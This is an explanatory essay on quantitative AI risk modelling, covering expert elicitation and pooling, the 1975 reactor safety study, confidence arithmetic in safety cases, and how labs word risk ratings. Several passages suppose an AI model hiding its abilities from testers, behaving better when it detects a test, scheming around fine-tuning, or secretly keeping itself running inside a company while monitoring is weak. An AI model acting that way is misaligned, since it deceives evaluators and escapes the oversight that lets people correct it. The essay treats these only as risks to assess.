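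In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two, expected damage fell, partly because the language model gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original ones, which cut off the high-damage end. A reader who saw only the totals might have concluded that AI was hampering those attackers. The team also modelled an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, which is probably the more relevant setting by now.

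Any model of this type can also give badly wrong estimates if it treats related steps as independent. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, reported on a workshop of 22 experts and found that most current models assume independence. Modelling every link between factors is laborious, since five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

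A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is a very capable hacker. If it is, it succeeds at each of three steps 90% of the time, and if it isn't, 1% of the time. Its overall chance of success at any one step is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 9.9%.

An analyst who treats the steps as independent would calculate 0.099³, or about 0.1%. The true chance of completing all three is about 0.1 × 0.9³, or 7.3%, which is about 75 times greater. Murray and colleagues reduce this error by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. They still leave out some dependencies, such as that more criminals would probably attempt an attack if AI made it more likely to succeed.

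### Asking experts in a structured way

Most of the numbers in these models come from expert judgment at some point. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the procedure that the SaferAI team used, a version of the Delphi method:

1. Each expert makes private estimates and writes down the reasons.
2. The experts see one another's estimates and discuss where they differ.
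3. Each expert privately makes a second set of estimates.
4. The organisers combine the second set.

Experts make their first round of estimates privately, which prevents a senior or confident person from setting everyone else's starting point. For each estimate, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. This makes them consider the extremes, which helps reduce overconfidence.

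The procedure doesn't remove ordinary mistakes. One of the nine experts gave a figure for criminals with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently after overlooking the original value. The team also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's gave wider ranges, as they arguably should when informed colleagues disagree. Some did, but others hardly adjusted their ranges.

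Organisers can also score experts on questions to which the organisers already know the answers, a method that Roger Cooke developed for engineering risks. They might ask each expert for ten 90% ranges, including one for the number of companies that ransomware gangs named as victims last year. About nine of a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the right answer. If only four of an expert's ranges do, the organisers can give that expert's other estimates less weight. The SaferAI team gave its experts some simple calibration exercises but weighted all the experts equally in the simulation. Scoring them would have been useful, although an expert who knows last year's ransomware figures well may still be poor at judging an unprecedented attack.

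The team tried a different check on a security specialist reviewing one of their models. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities he had to review, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. He was only one reviewer, but a lab could easily run the same test to see whether its own reviewers are reading carefully.

There are few biological attacks to count, so researchers have asked people to estimate the probability of the whole event directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median specialist estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists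 on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

Another approach is to start from a possible experimental result and estimate how it would change the risk. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti asks how much more likely a lone attacker would be to cause an epidemic if AI increased the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The estimate still takes a lot of judgment, but a lab can run a study to test whether AI helps undergraduates that much.

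### Pooling five experts who disagree

The simplest way to combine *n* probabilities is the arithmetic mean:

*p* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*) / *n*.

The main alternative uses odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To find the geometric mean of odds, the organisers convert each expert's probability to odds *oᵢ* = *pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*), multiply them together and take the *n*th root:

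*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *oₙ*)^(1/*n*).

They then convert the result back into a probability, *p* = *O* / (1 + *O*).

In a hypothetical panel, five experts estimate the yearly chance that attackers use a lab's model to black out a large city for a week. Their answers are 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 10% and 20%. The arithmetic mean is 6.1%, the geometric mean of odds gives 0.9%, and the median is 0.2%. Both means fall between 0.2% and 10%, a range in which no expert gave an answer. A lab could report any of the three figures as "the experts' estimate".

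The right way to combine experts' estimates depends on why they disagree. If one expert is right and each is equally likely to be, the arithmetic mean is the correct probability. It is also the natural choice for calculating expected harm. The geometric mean is more suitable if the experts disagree mostly because small probabilities are hard to judge, since it treats an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low as equally large errors.

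The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to high outliers, and the geometric method to very low ones. If the most worried expert says 40% instead of 20%, the arithmetic mean rises from 6.1% to 10.1%, while the geometric result rises from 0.9% to 1.1%. If one of the least worried says 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric result falls from 0.9% to less than 0.4%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric result zero. A lab that wanted a low figure could choose the geometric method and recruit one very confident optimist, so labs should commit to a method before seeing the answers. The SaferAI team's simulation picks experts at random with equal chances, which gives the same average as the arithmetic mean.

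Whichever method it uses, the lab should publish enough for readers to see both camps. In this case it could write:

> Five experts put the yearly chance of this event at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 10% and 20%. The arithmetic mean is 6.1% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.9%. The experts disagree about whether attackers could evade our monitoring, and the three who gave the lowest estimates assumed that attackers could not. One expert lowered their estimate from 5% to 0.2% after the discussion. An outside team will test the monitoring in March.

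As with Ben's 1%, an executive can then see that a test might settle much of the doubt.

### How accurate experts and forecasters have been

Researchers have tested forecasters on a few questions related to AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes one test from 2025. A group called Active Site was running a randomised trial of whether language models improve people's practical skills in a biology laboratory, and the institute asked people to predict the results. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology.

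After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that the risk of an outbreak would double if a later trial found that AI made people five times more successful. Their forecasts moved much closer together once they had seen the results and one another's answers. The evidence may have persuaded them, or they may have copied each other. Organisers could find out by showing one group only the results and another group only other people's forecasts.

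Forecasters have done worse at predicting how fast AI would improve. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3% that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Most specialists whom Williams and colleagues surveyed expected AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by spring 2025.

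These results suggest that labs should use a mix of people, and should ask them separately when AI will reach a certain ability and what the risk would be if it did. The survey's 1.5% may be useful even though the specialists were wrong about the date. But performance on a laboratory trial or a mathematics contest is only weak evidence that someone can tell a 0.3% yearly risk of an epidemic from a 0.03% one.

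### What happened to the reactor safety study

Nuclear engineers have already published a numerical risk estimate for an accident that had not yet happened. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It was the first large-scale use of event trees, which follow a fault forward to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it. Jackson and colleagues cite the study as an inspiration for their work.

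Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of operation. In the summary, they compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with dangers such as air crashes, dam failures and meteorites. In the charts, nuclear accidents appeared far less likely to kill large numbers of people than almost any other danger. The team acknowledged in notes to the charts that the nuclear probabilities could be five times too high or too low, and the casualty figures four times.

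After criticism from scientists and members of Congress, the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". The reviewers pointed to thin data and the difficulty of modelling failures with a common cause, which is the same problem that the related steps raise in the hacking example. They also thought the summary described the full study poorly and had encouraged people to misuse it.

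In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The United States had about 70 power reactors at the time, so the study's estimate implied that a core would melt at one of them roughly once every 290 years. One accident can't prove such an estimate wrong, but it made the narrow error bounds look even less credible.

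The method remained in use, and Lewis's group had recommended using it more widely. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Regulators could have benefited from the team's breakdown of risk by cause even if they had ignored its estimate of total risk.

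### Whether such numbers are fit to publish

The case against publishing totals from AI risk models is strong, because AI modellers know less about their subject than Rasmussen knew about valves and pumps. Jackson and colleagues report that small changes in uncertain inputs can greatly change a model's results, and that adding detail to a model with poor data may give only a false sense of accuracy. A model also covers only the scenarios its modellers thought of, so many current totals may be lower bounds. Murray and colleagues advise against using their own exact figures to make decisions.

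The usual reply is that a lab has to make the same guess to call a risk "low". The assessor must have some idea of how many people might try to cause the harm and how often they would succeed, even if she never writes it down. If she writes down her estimates, a critic can dispute a specific one, for example by saying that 60% is too high for the first step. Murray and colleagues add that "damage will increase tenfold" is much easier to prove wrong than "damage will increase significantly".

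This reply is convincing about the individual steps but less so about the total. Outside specialists can check the steps, while journalists and politicians will mostly repeat the total, as they did with Rasmussen's. A lab could publish all its estimates for the steps, give the total only as a range of powers of ten, and state which scenarios it left out. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models on different assumptions. If the models disagree about the total but agree on which safeguard would help most, the lab can act on that agreement.

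### Limits on risk

In some industries, regulators set a limit on the probability of a specific harm. US aviation rules require that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years of continuous flight). A similar limit for AI might require that a model have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing 1,000 deaths.

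*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines risk thresholds as limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept. Labs mostly use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. Risk thresholds deal more directly with what people care about. A model that can help with an attack may still pose little risk if its safeguards are good, and two modest abilities may be dangerous together.

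A company could use a risk threshold directly, by refusing to release any model whose estimated risk exceeds it. The paper recommends a more limited role for now, on the grounds that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably enough. Companies would use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They could use risk thresholds more directly if estimates became more reliable.

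Their caution seems justified. A lab whose range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 could claim to be under or over a limit of 1 in 10,000, depending on which figure it chose. If the estimate is really a lower bound, a figure above the limit shows that the model is too risky, but a figure below it doesn't show that the model is safe.

Applying a general limit to one scenario also requires an estimate of that scenario's share of the total. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add $10 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime, and a lab assumes that its ransomware scenario accounts for 1% of the total, which makes the limit for that scenario $100 million. If the true share is 0.2%, the limit should have been $20 million, and a lab that measured $60 million would wrongly conclude that it was within the limit.

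## How doubt adds up across a safety case

A lab writes a safety case to persuade other people that its reasoning about a risk is sound. The safety case sets out that reasoning as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. Small doubts about many parts of the tree can add up to a large doubt about the main claim, and someone who reads only the summary can't see this.

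### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Barrett and colleagues illustrate the structure with a fragment of a cyber-misuse case, using hypothetical details. It deals with new kinds of cyberattack, which a developer can't test for because nobody has seen them yet. The developer claims instead that it would notice such an attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three narrower claims support this:

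- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.

The argument from these claims to the seven-day limit works only if staff carry out the three activities in sequence and without delays, so the case states that condition as a "side-claim". Each narrower claim also needs evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. For example, one piece of evidence is that the developer has successfully tested its shutdown procedure, and the side-claim is that the test was representative of real conditions. The fragment therefore has seven parts that could be wrong: three inferences from evidence, their three side-claims, and the side-claim about delays.

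A defeater may be a reason to think that a claim is false, that the evidence for it is poor, or that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support it. Barrett and colleagues give two defeaters for this fragment. Attackers have sometimes used new methods for weeks before anyone noticed, and executives under pressure to keep a product online might ignore the shutdown procedure.

They judged the fragment with Assurance 2.0, a general method for safety cases. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set it out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and revised its calculations in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). Assessors using the method do four things before they calculate any overall probability:

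1. They check that each claim follows logically from the claims and side-claims beneath it.
2. They weigh the evidence and decide whether it is strong enough to treat the claim it supports as true.
3. They search for defeaters, then either refute them or change the system or the argument.
4. They list the doubts that remain and decide whether the risk from them is acceptable.

Assessors weigh evidence by asking how much it changed the probability they assign to a claim. If a claim is 92% probable after a test, the test may have added little, because the claim may already have been 90% probable. One measure is log(P(C|E) / P(C)), which compares the probability of claim C with and without evidence E. A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising if the claim were false. For instance, a developer might monitor both criminals' online chats and warnings from corporate security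 teams. The combination is more informative if each source reveals attacks that the other misses. Assurance 2.0 has no fixed threshold for how much weight is enough.

Remaining doubts are harder to handle for AI than for most machines. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors accept minor doubts if there are few of them. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a software checker might be fine, but a hundred might not. A developer that wants to accept some doubt about its AI monitoring, however, has to estimate the damage from attacks that nobody has yet imagined. Barrett and colleagues found no good solution to this problem, and suggest that developers put more emphasis on being able to withstand such attacks.

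Barrett and colleagues recommend using outside challengers, who can find serious defeaters. In one case they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch a missile by accident. One participant credited the reviewers' different mindset, since they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

### Why 95% confidence needs 99.3% in every part

Suppose a claim holds only if all of its *n* parts are true, and the assessors' confidence in each part is *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The doubt about a part is 1 − *p*. The chance that at least one part is false can't be greater than all the doubts added together, so

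confidence in the claim ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *pₙ*)].

This is the "sum of doubts" rule. Barrett and colleagues write that it assumes the parts are independent, but it holds however they are related. If the parts really are independent, assessors can use the "product" rule instead:

confidence in the claim = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*.

Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% to the three inferences from evidence; 80%, 90% and 70% to their side-claims; and 80% to the side-claim about delays. The doubts add up to 150%, so the guaranteed confidence under the sum rule is zero. The product rule gives 17%.

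They then worked backwards from a target of 95% for the whole fragment, with the same confidence *p* in all seven parts. Under the sum rule,

1 − 7(1 − *p*) = 0.95, so *p* = 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.99286.

Under the product rule,

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.95^(1/7) = 0.99270.

Both come to about 99.3%. The rules give similar results when the doubts are small, because two parts are then very unlikely to fail at once.

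A full safety case has many more parts. If it had 100, each would need about 99.95% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. Under the product rule, 99% confidence in each would give only 37% for the whole. Even the eight numbered claims in Anthropic's August argument about misalignment would need about 99.4% each to reach 95% together, if all of them had to be true. Nobody can predict with 99% confidence whether executives would switch off a profitable product. Barrett and colleagues conclude that such confidence would be very hard to reach, and add that even 95% may be too low for the most dangerous systems.

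The rules also penalise careful authors. An assessor who notices a hidden condition and writes it down as a side-claim lowers the calculated confidence, even though the doubt already existed. A lab could raise the calculated confidence by leaving conditions out.

The calculation is more useful for deciding what to work on. If refuting the defeater about undetected attacks raised confidence in that evidence from 60% to 85%, confidence in the fragment would rise from 17% to 25%. If refuting the defeater about the shutdown procedure raised confidence in that evidence from 80% to 90%, confidence in the fragment would rise only to 20%. Barrett and colleagues combine this gain with the effort required and the chance that the defeater is correct. On their invented figures, the developer should investigate the monitoring first.

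### Getting the probabilities from a language model

The rules need a probability for every part at the bottom of the tree. Barrett and colleagues had no panel of human experts, so they ran a Delphi process with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small, long outdated OpenAI model. They gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. They ran up to five rounds of estimates and feedback, stopping early if the estimates' standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

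The researchers tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions appeared after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended that October. The simulated panel was better calibrated on these questions than the site's human forecasters, who gave more extreme probabilities. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

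The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters was correct. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%, including 71% for cyber risks outpacing the monitoring and 67% for developers having reasons not to shut a system down. The panel gave 19% to the eighth defeater, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning (extra training that testers can use to bring out hidden abilities). Over ten repetitions, the estimates for each defeater had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

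The method is repeatable, but 50 copies of one model share blind spots. Good calibration is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecaster can be well calibrated by giving every question the same average probability. The panel's seven answers were so similar that it may have been doing something close to this. The weighting could also reward an expert who ignored a good argument from the others. Barrett and colleagues themselves expect labs to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

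### When parts share a cause of failure

In the fragment, the same team and budget might support the monitoring, the revision of the safety case and the shutdown. If that team were badly understaffed, all three would probably fail together. When a claim needs every part to be true, a shared cause of failure leaves more confidence in the claim than independent failures would, provided confidence in each part is the same. With seven parts at 99% each, confidence in the whole claim is 93.2% if the parts fail independently. It is 99% if one shared cause accounts for all the failures, because the parts then fail only in the same 1% of cases.

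The effect is the opposite when a lab offers several arguments for one claim and needs only one of them to be right. Suppose it has two arguments that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, one from automated tests and one from expert testers, with a 5% doubt about each. If the arguments are independent, both are wrong only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the model hid its abilities from everyone, which would make both arguments wrong. The remaining doubt about each is then about 3.1% in the cases where the model hid nothing, and the chance that both are wrong is

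0.02 + 0.98 × 0.031² ≈ 2.1%.

That is eight times higher than in the independent case. No number of further tests would bring it below 2% if the model could fool them in the same way.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the sum and product rules for general use, because the calculated confidence always falls as you move up the tree, almost regardless of the argument's content. They now choose a formula according to how the claims work together. The table applies their formulas to three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

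| How the three claims support the parent | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, relationship unknown | 1 minus the sum of doubts | at least 55% |
| All must hold, independent | product | 61.2% |
| Each depends on the ones before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 (chances given that the earlier claims hold) | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk (50%, 30%, 20%) | weighted average | 86.5% |
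| Each removes the same doubts | highest of the three | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently | 1 minus the product of doubts | 99.7% |

Doubt about the parent claim ranges from 0.3% to 45%, even though confidence in the three claims hardly changes. A lab that publishes a calculated confidence therefore needs to say which formula it used and why. In Barrett and colleagues' fragment, each activity depends on the ones before it. Bloomfield and Rushby think the product rule is right there because the estimates already allow for this dependence. They get 21.8% instead of 17% because they leave out the side-claim about delays.

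One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples shows that their new method can still mislead. If testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and a separate software analysis gives 90%, the two together give 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two are diverse enough, and get just under 90%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. If the only worry is that the two might overlap completely, a better estimate is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

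### A one-in-a-million risk and a flawed argument

A safety case may conclude that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, that is only the chance of catastrophe if the argument is right. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The overall risk is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

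Suppose the claimed risk is one in a million and there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + P(X|not A) × 0.01.

The answer depends almost entirely on how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument were wrong.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 9,900 |
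| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |

To keep the overall risk near one in a million, the lab would have to show that the risk is no more than about 1 in 10,000 even if its argument is flawed. More precise calculations within the original argument wouldn't help.

A 1% chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a safety analysis that put the risk of a particle collider on Long Island destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was wrong somewhere.

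Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural particle collisions, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw was harmless. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of much smaller odds, below 10⁻⁴⁰, for a similar disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a figure like that by itself.

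A flaw in the argument for a 50% estimate could mean that the risk is lower just as easily as higher, but an estimate of one in a million has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid everything, even though no argument is certain, because independent arguments reduce the doubt and harmless acts such as dropping a pencil have no plausible way of ending the world. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong, their reasoning would raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million in their main example.

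The formula matters much less for larger risks. If a lab reports a 1% risk, and there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed and the risk is really 10%, the total rises only to about 1.1%. The formula matters most when a lab claims a tiny risk, especially since AI risk assessors have already missed whole routes to harm, as Anthropic's did with its unfiltered contractor platforms.

### What a run of clean tests can prove

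Test results often form the bottom of the tree. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and after 3,000 that it is below 0.1%. A service that handles 10 million similar requests each day could still have up to 10,000 failures a day.

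The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, the system hasn't changed since, and the testers would recognise a failure. AI tests often don't meet these conditions. A lab that writes 3,000 prompts by varying 30 templates may learn little more than it would from 30 trials, which would put the bound at 10% instead of 0.1%. Attackers search for prompts that work, rather than choosing them at random, and then share them. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, and users may later give it tools that the testers never tried.

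Failing to recognise failures can matter just as much. In an example with invented probabilities, Bloomfield and Rushby describe software tests with an unreliable "oracle", the means of deciding whether the software passed. Correct software passes 98.5% of the time, but incorrect software also passes 33% of the time. If the developers first make sure that the specification is easy to test, the oracle improves and incorrect software passes only 13% of the time. In AI testing, the oracle is often another language model or a hurried human grader, so a lab should report how many known failures its graders catch.

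### The case against calculating confidence

Engineers debated these calculations well before anyone applied them to AI. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve techniques for NASA and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. They couldn't build fair examples for the other three.

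With some techniques, good evidence can hide bad evidence. In one example, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence on one of them strongly suggested that its safeguard did not work. The calculated support for the system's safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When Graydon and Holloway relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, support dropped to 0.08, though nothing about the system had changed. With another technique, confidence that the list of hazards was complete could fall from 99.9% to 0.1% while confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86%. A third technique could give the highest rating to a hazard list by two incompetent engineers if they had worked independently and someone had recorded their training.

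Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the input probabilities. The best evidence that any technique worked was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Repeatable answers from a systematic method don't show that it works, because always answering "medium" is also repeatable. The same applies to the steady answers from Barrett and colleagues' simulated panel. Graydon and Holloway propose checking whether different assessors reach similar results, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system score alike, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

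Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these examples would never reach the calculation in Assurance 2.0. Assessors first have to judge every part of a case sound, so they would already have rejected a case with a failed safeguard or a hazard list they had almost no confidence in. The formula also multiplies by confidence in the hazard list, so near-zero confidence in the list would bring the total close to zero. They consider the example of relabelled hazards contrived, because assessors who split up evidence should have less confidence in each piece. In a March 2026 version of the paper, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) still say that the counterexamples don't affect their method.

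This deals with the worst examples, but it relies on assessors noticing the weak part themselves. It also doesn't answer the complaint about evidence, since nobody has yet run Graydon and Holloway's proposed checks on Assurance 2.0. Practitioners remain sceptical. In a 2024 interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, only one of 19 interviewees viewed quantitative methods positively and 13 viewed them negatively.

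The two sides differ less over how to use the numbers. In 2024 slides on Assurance 2.0, the security company NCC Group says the calculations are meant to explore trade-offs, "not deliver verdict". Barrett and colleagues agree that the results are useful for comparing versions of an argument but not as a trusted figure for the whole argument. A lab following this advice would use the calculation to find and publish its weakest claims, and would not put an overall figure such as "95% confident" on the first page.

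### Showing confidence to executives

Executives still need something shorter than the full tree. Barrett and colleagues recommend a chart with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, agreement among reviewers and the calculated confidence. Agreement should count as high only if the reviewers include people with different incentives, such as regulators. In their sample chart the calculated confidence is low, and they expect an executive to ask why.

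Barrett and colleagues also advise labs to define phrases like "unacceptable risk" with a probability and an amount of harm, and to write "a 10% chance of harm" instead of "a 90% chance of no harm", because the positive version may encourage people to take risks. The evaluator can add a signed statement of what they checked, including which doubts and biases. Labs should also test their charts in randomised trials and keep the designers out of the feedback rounds. Barrett and colleagues didn't test their own chart, so we don't know whether executives would understand it better than a good paragraph.

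They also suggest changing the top-level claim. "Deployment does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" is so absolute that confidence in it will probably be low. A lab could instead claim that the yearly chance of more than $1 billion in damage is below 1%, then say separately how confident it is in that limit and which part of the argument it trusts least.

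## How labs word their risk conclusions today

Labs' headline risk conclusions usually do not give readers an event, a period and a probability to dispute, as "the yearly chance of more than $1 billion in damage is below 1%" would. Anthropic rates risk with phrases such as "very low but not negligible", while several other labs have built their policies around what a model can do.

### What the labs rate

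The table compares Anthropic's 2026 risk reports with the safety policies that four other labs had in 2025.

| Lab | What it rates | Main terms | Where it draws the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Catastrophic risk, with safeguards in place | "Very low", "low" | No stated probability |
| OpenAI | Capability | "High", "Critical" | "High" if the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones |
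| Google DeepMind | Capability | A "critical capability level", reached or not | A written description of the ability, with an earlier alert threshold for tests |
| Meta | Help towards a catastrophic scenario | "Moderate", "high", "critical" | "Critical" if the model would uniquely enable the scenario |
| xAI | Behaviour in tests | Pass or fail | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests |

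None of these lines gives a probability of catastrophe. OpenAI defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But a model counted as "High" if it could make such harm easier to cause, whether the yearly chance of that harm was 10% or one in a million.

xAI's limit is a real frequency, which a tester can measure by sending a model a thousand forbidden requests and counting the answers. It still isn't a measure of risk. A model that answers 4% of such requests would pass, but an attacker who tried 20 separate times would have about a 56% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.96^20).

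Rating words can also refer to different things at different labs. OpenAI uses "High" to describe a model's ability before safeguards, while Anthropic uses "low" to describe the risk that remains after them. The same model could receive both ratings, and a journalist comparing them might wrongly conclude that the labs disagreed.

### Anthropic's ratings in February

Anthropic's February report has a summary table with a rating for each of four threats. The main text adds details that the ratings leave out.

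| Threat | Rating in the summary | What the main text adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | "Very low but not negligible" | The outcome of most concern is a rise of 50% or more in the chance of a global catastrophe |
| Automated research and development | "Very low" | The assessors had no consensus on a specific likelihood |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | "A great deal of uncertainty" remains in the methods of assessment |
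| Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | The assessors had not seen enough capability to help even well-resourced groups |

The summary contains no probability or time period for any of the four ratings and doesn't mention disagreement. Only the last rating includes anything like a statement of confidence. Its phrase "substantial uncertainty" is better than nothing, but a reader can't tell whether the assessors lacked evidence, disagreed with each other or expected to learn more soon.

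The "very low" sabotage rating describes the chance that Anthropic's models cause a 50% proportional increase in the risk of a global catastrophe. If that risk were 4% without any sabotage, such an increase would take it to 6%. Anthropic explained this in the text and a footnote, but someone who read only the table could easily think the rating was for the catastrophe itself.

The rating for automated research is the only one of the four without a qualifier, although it covers the threat on which the assessors admitted having no consensus. They made this admission on page 58. The two statements are compatible, because they concern different parts of one calculation:

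chance of catastrophe = chance that the models can automate research × chance of catastrophe if they can.

The assessors were confident that the first factor was tiny, but disagreed about the second. If the first factor is 0.1% and estimates of the second run from 10% to 90%, the resulting risk estimates range from 0.01% to 0.09%, which might all count as "very low". If the first factor rises to 20%, the same disagreement produces risk estimates from 2% to 18%. This disagreement therefore matters more as models improve. Readers would need to know how wide it was, but Anthropic gave neither the range of opinion nor the reasons for it.

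The February assessors gave automated research the same rating for marginal and absolute risk. The same rating can fit both if both are tiny, but readers can't tell from it how far apart the two risks are.

For sabotage, they also described eight pathways to harm and rated the defences against each as weak, moderate or strong. For example, their defences against a model secretly keeping itself running inside the company were that the model was unlikely to try, which they rated "moderate", and monitoring, which they rated "weak". They had no rule for combining these grades into the overall conclusion of "very low but not negligible" risk. They named the parts of the argument that mattered most and warned that a substantial change in any of them could substantially increase the risk. That warning is more useful than the grades because reviewers can use it to decide where to look.

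### How "very low" became "low"

In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues called misalignment risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and the February 2026 report used nearly the same phrase. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, as very low but higher than for previous models. The category "very low" was therefore wide enough for the risk to rise noticeably within it.

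In April, Anthropic also became less sure of one of its arguments. It had reasoned that earlier models had been used widely without consistently defying instructions, so the next one probably wouldn't either. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the company gave this argument less weight because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than its predecessors. This clearly states lower confidence and the reason for it, but only for one argument, not the final rating.

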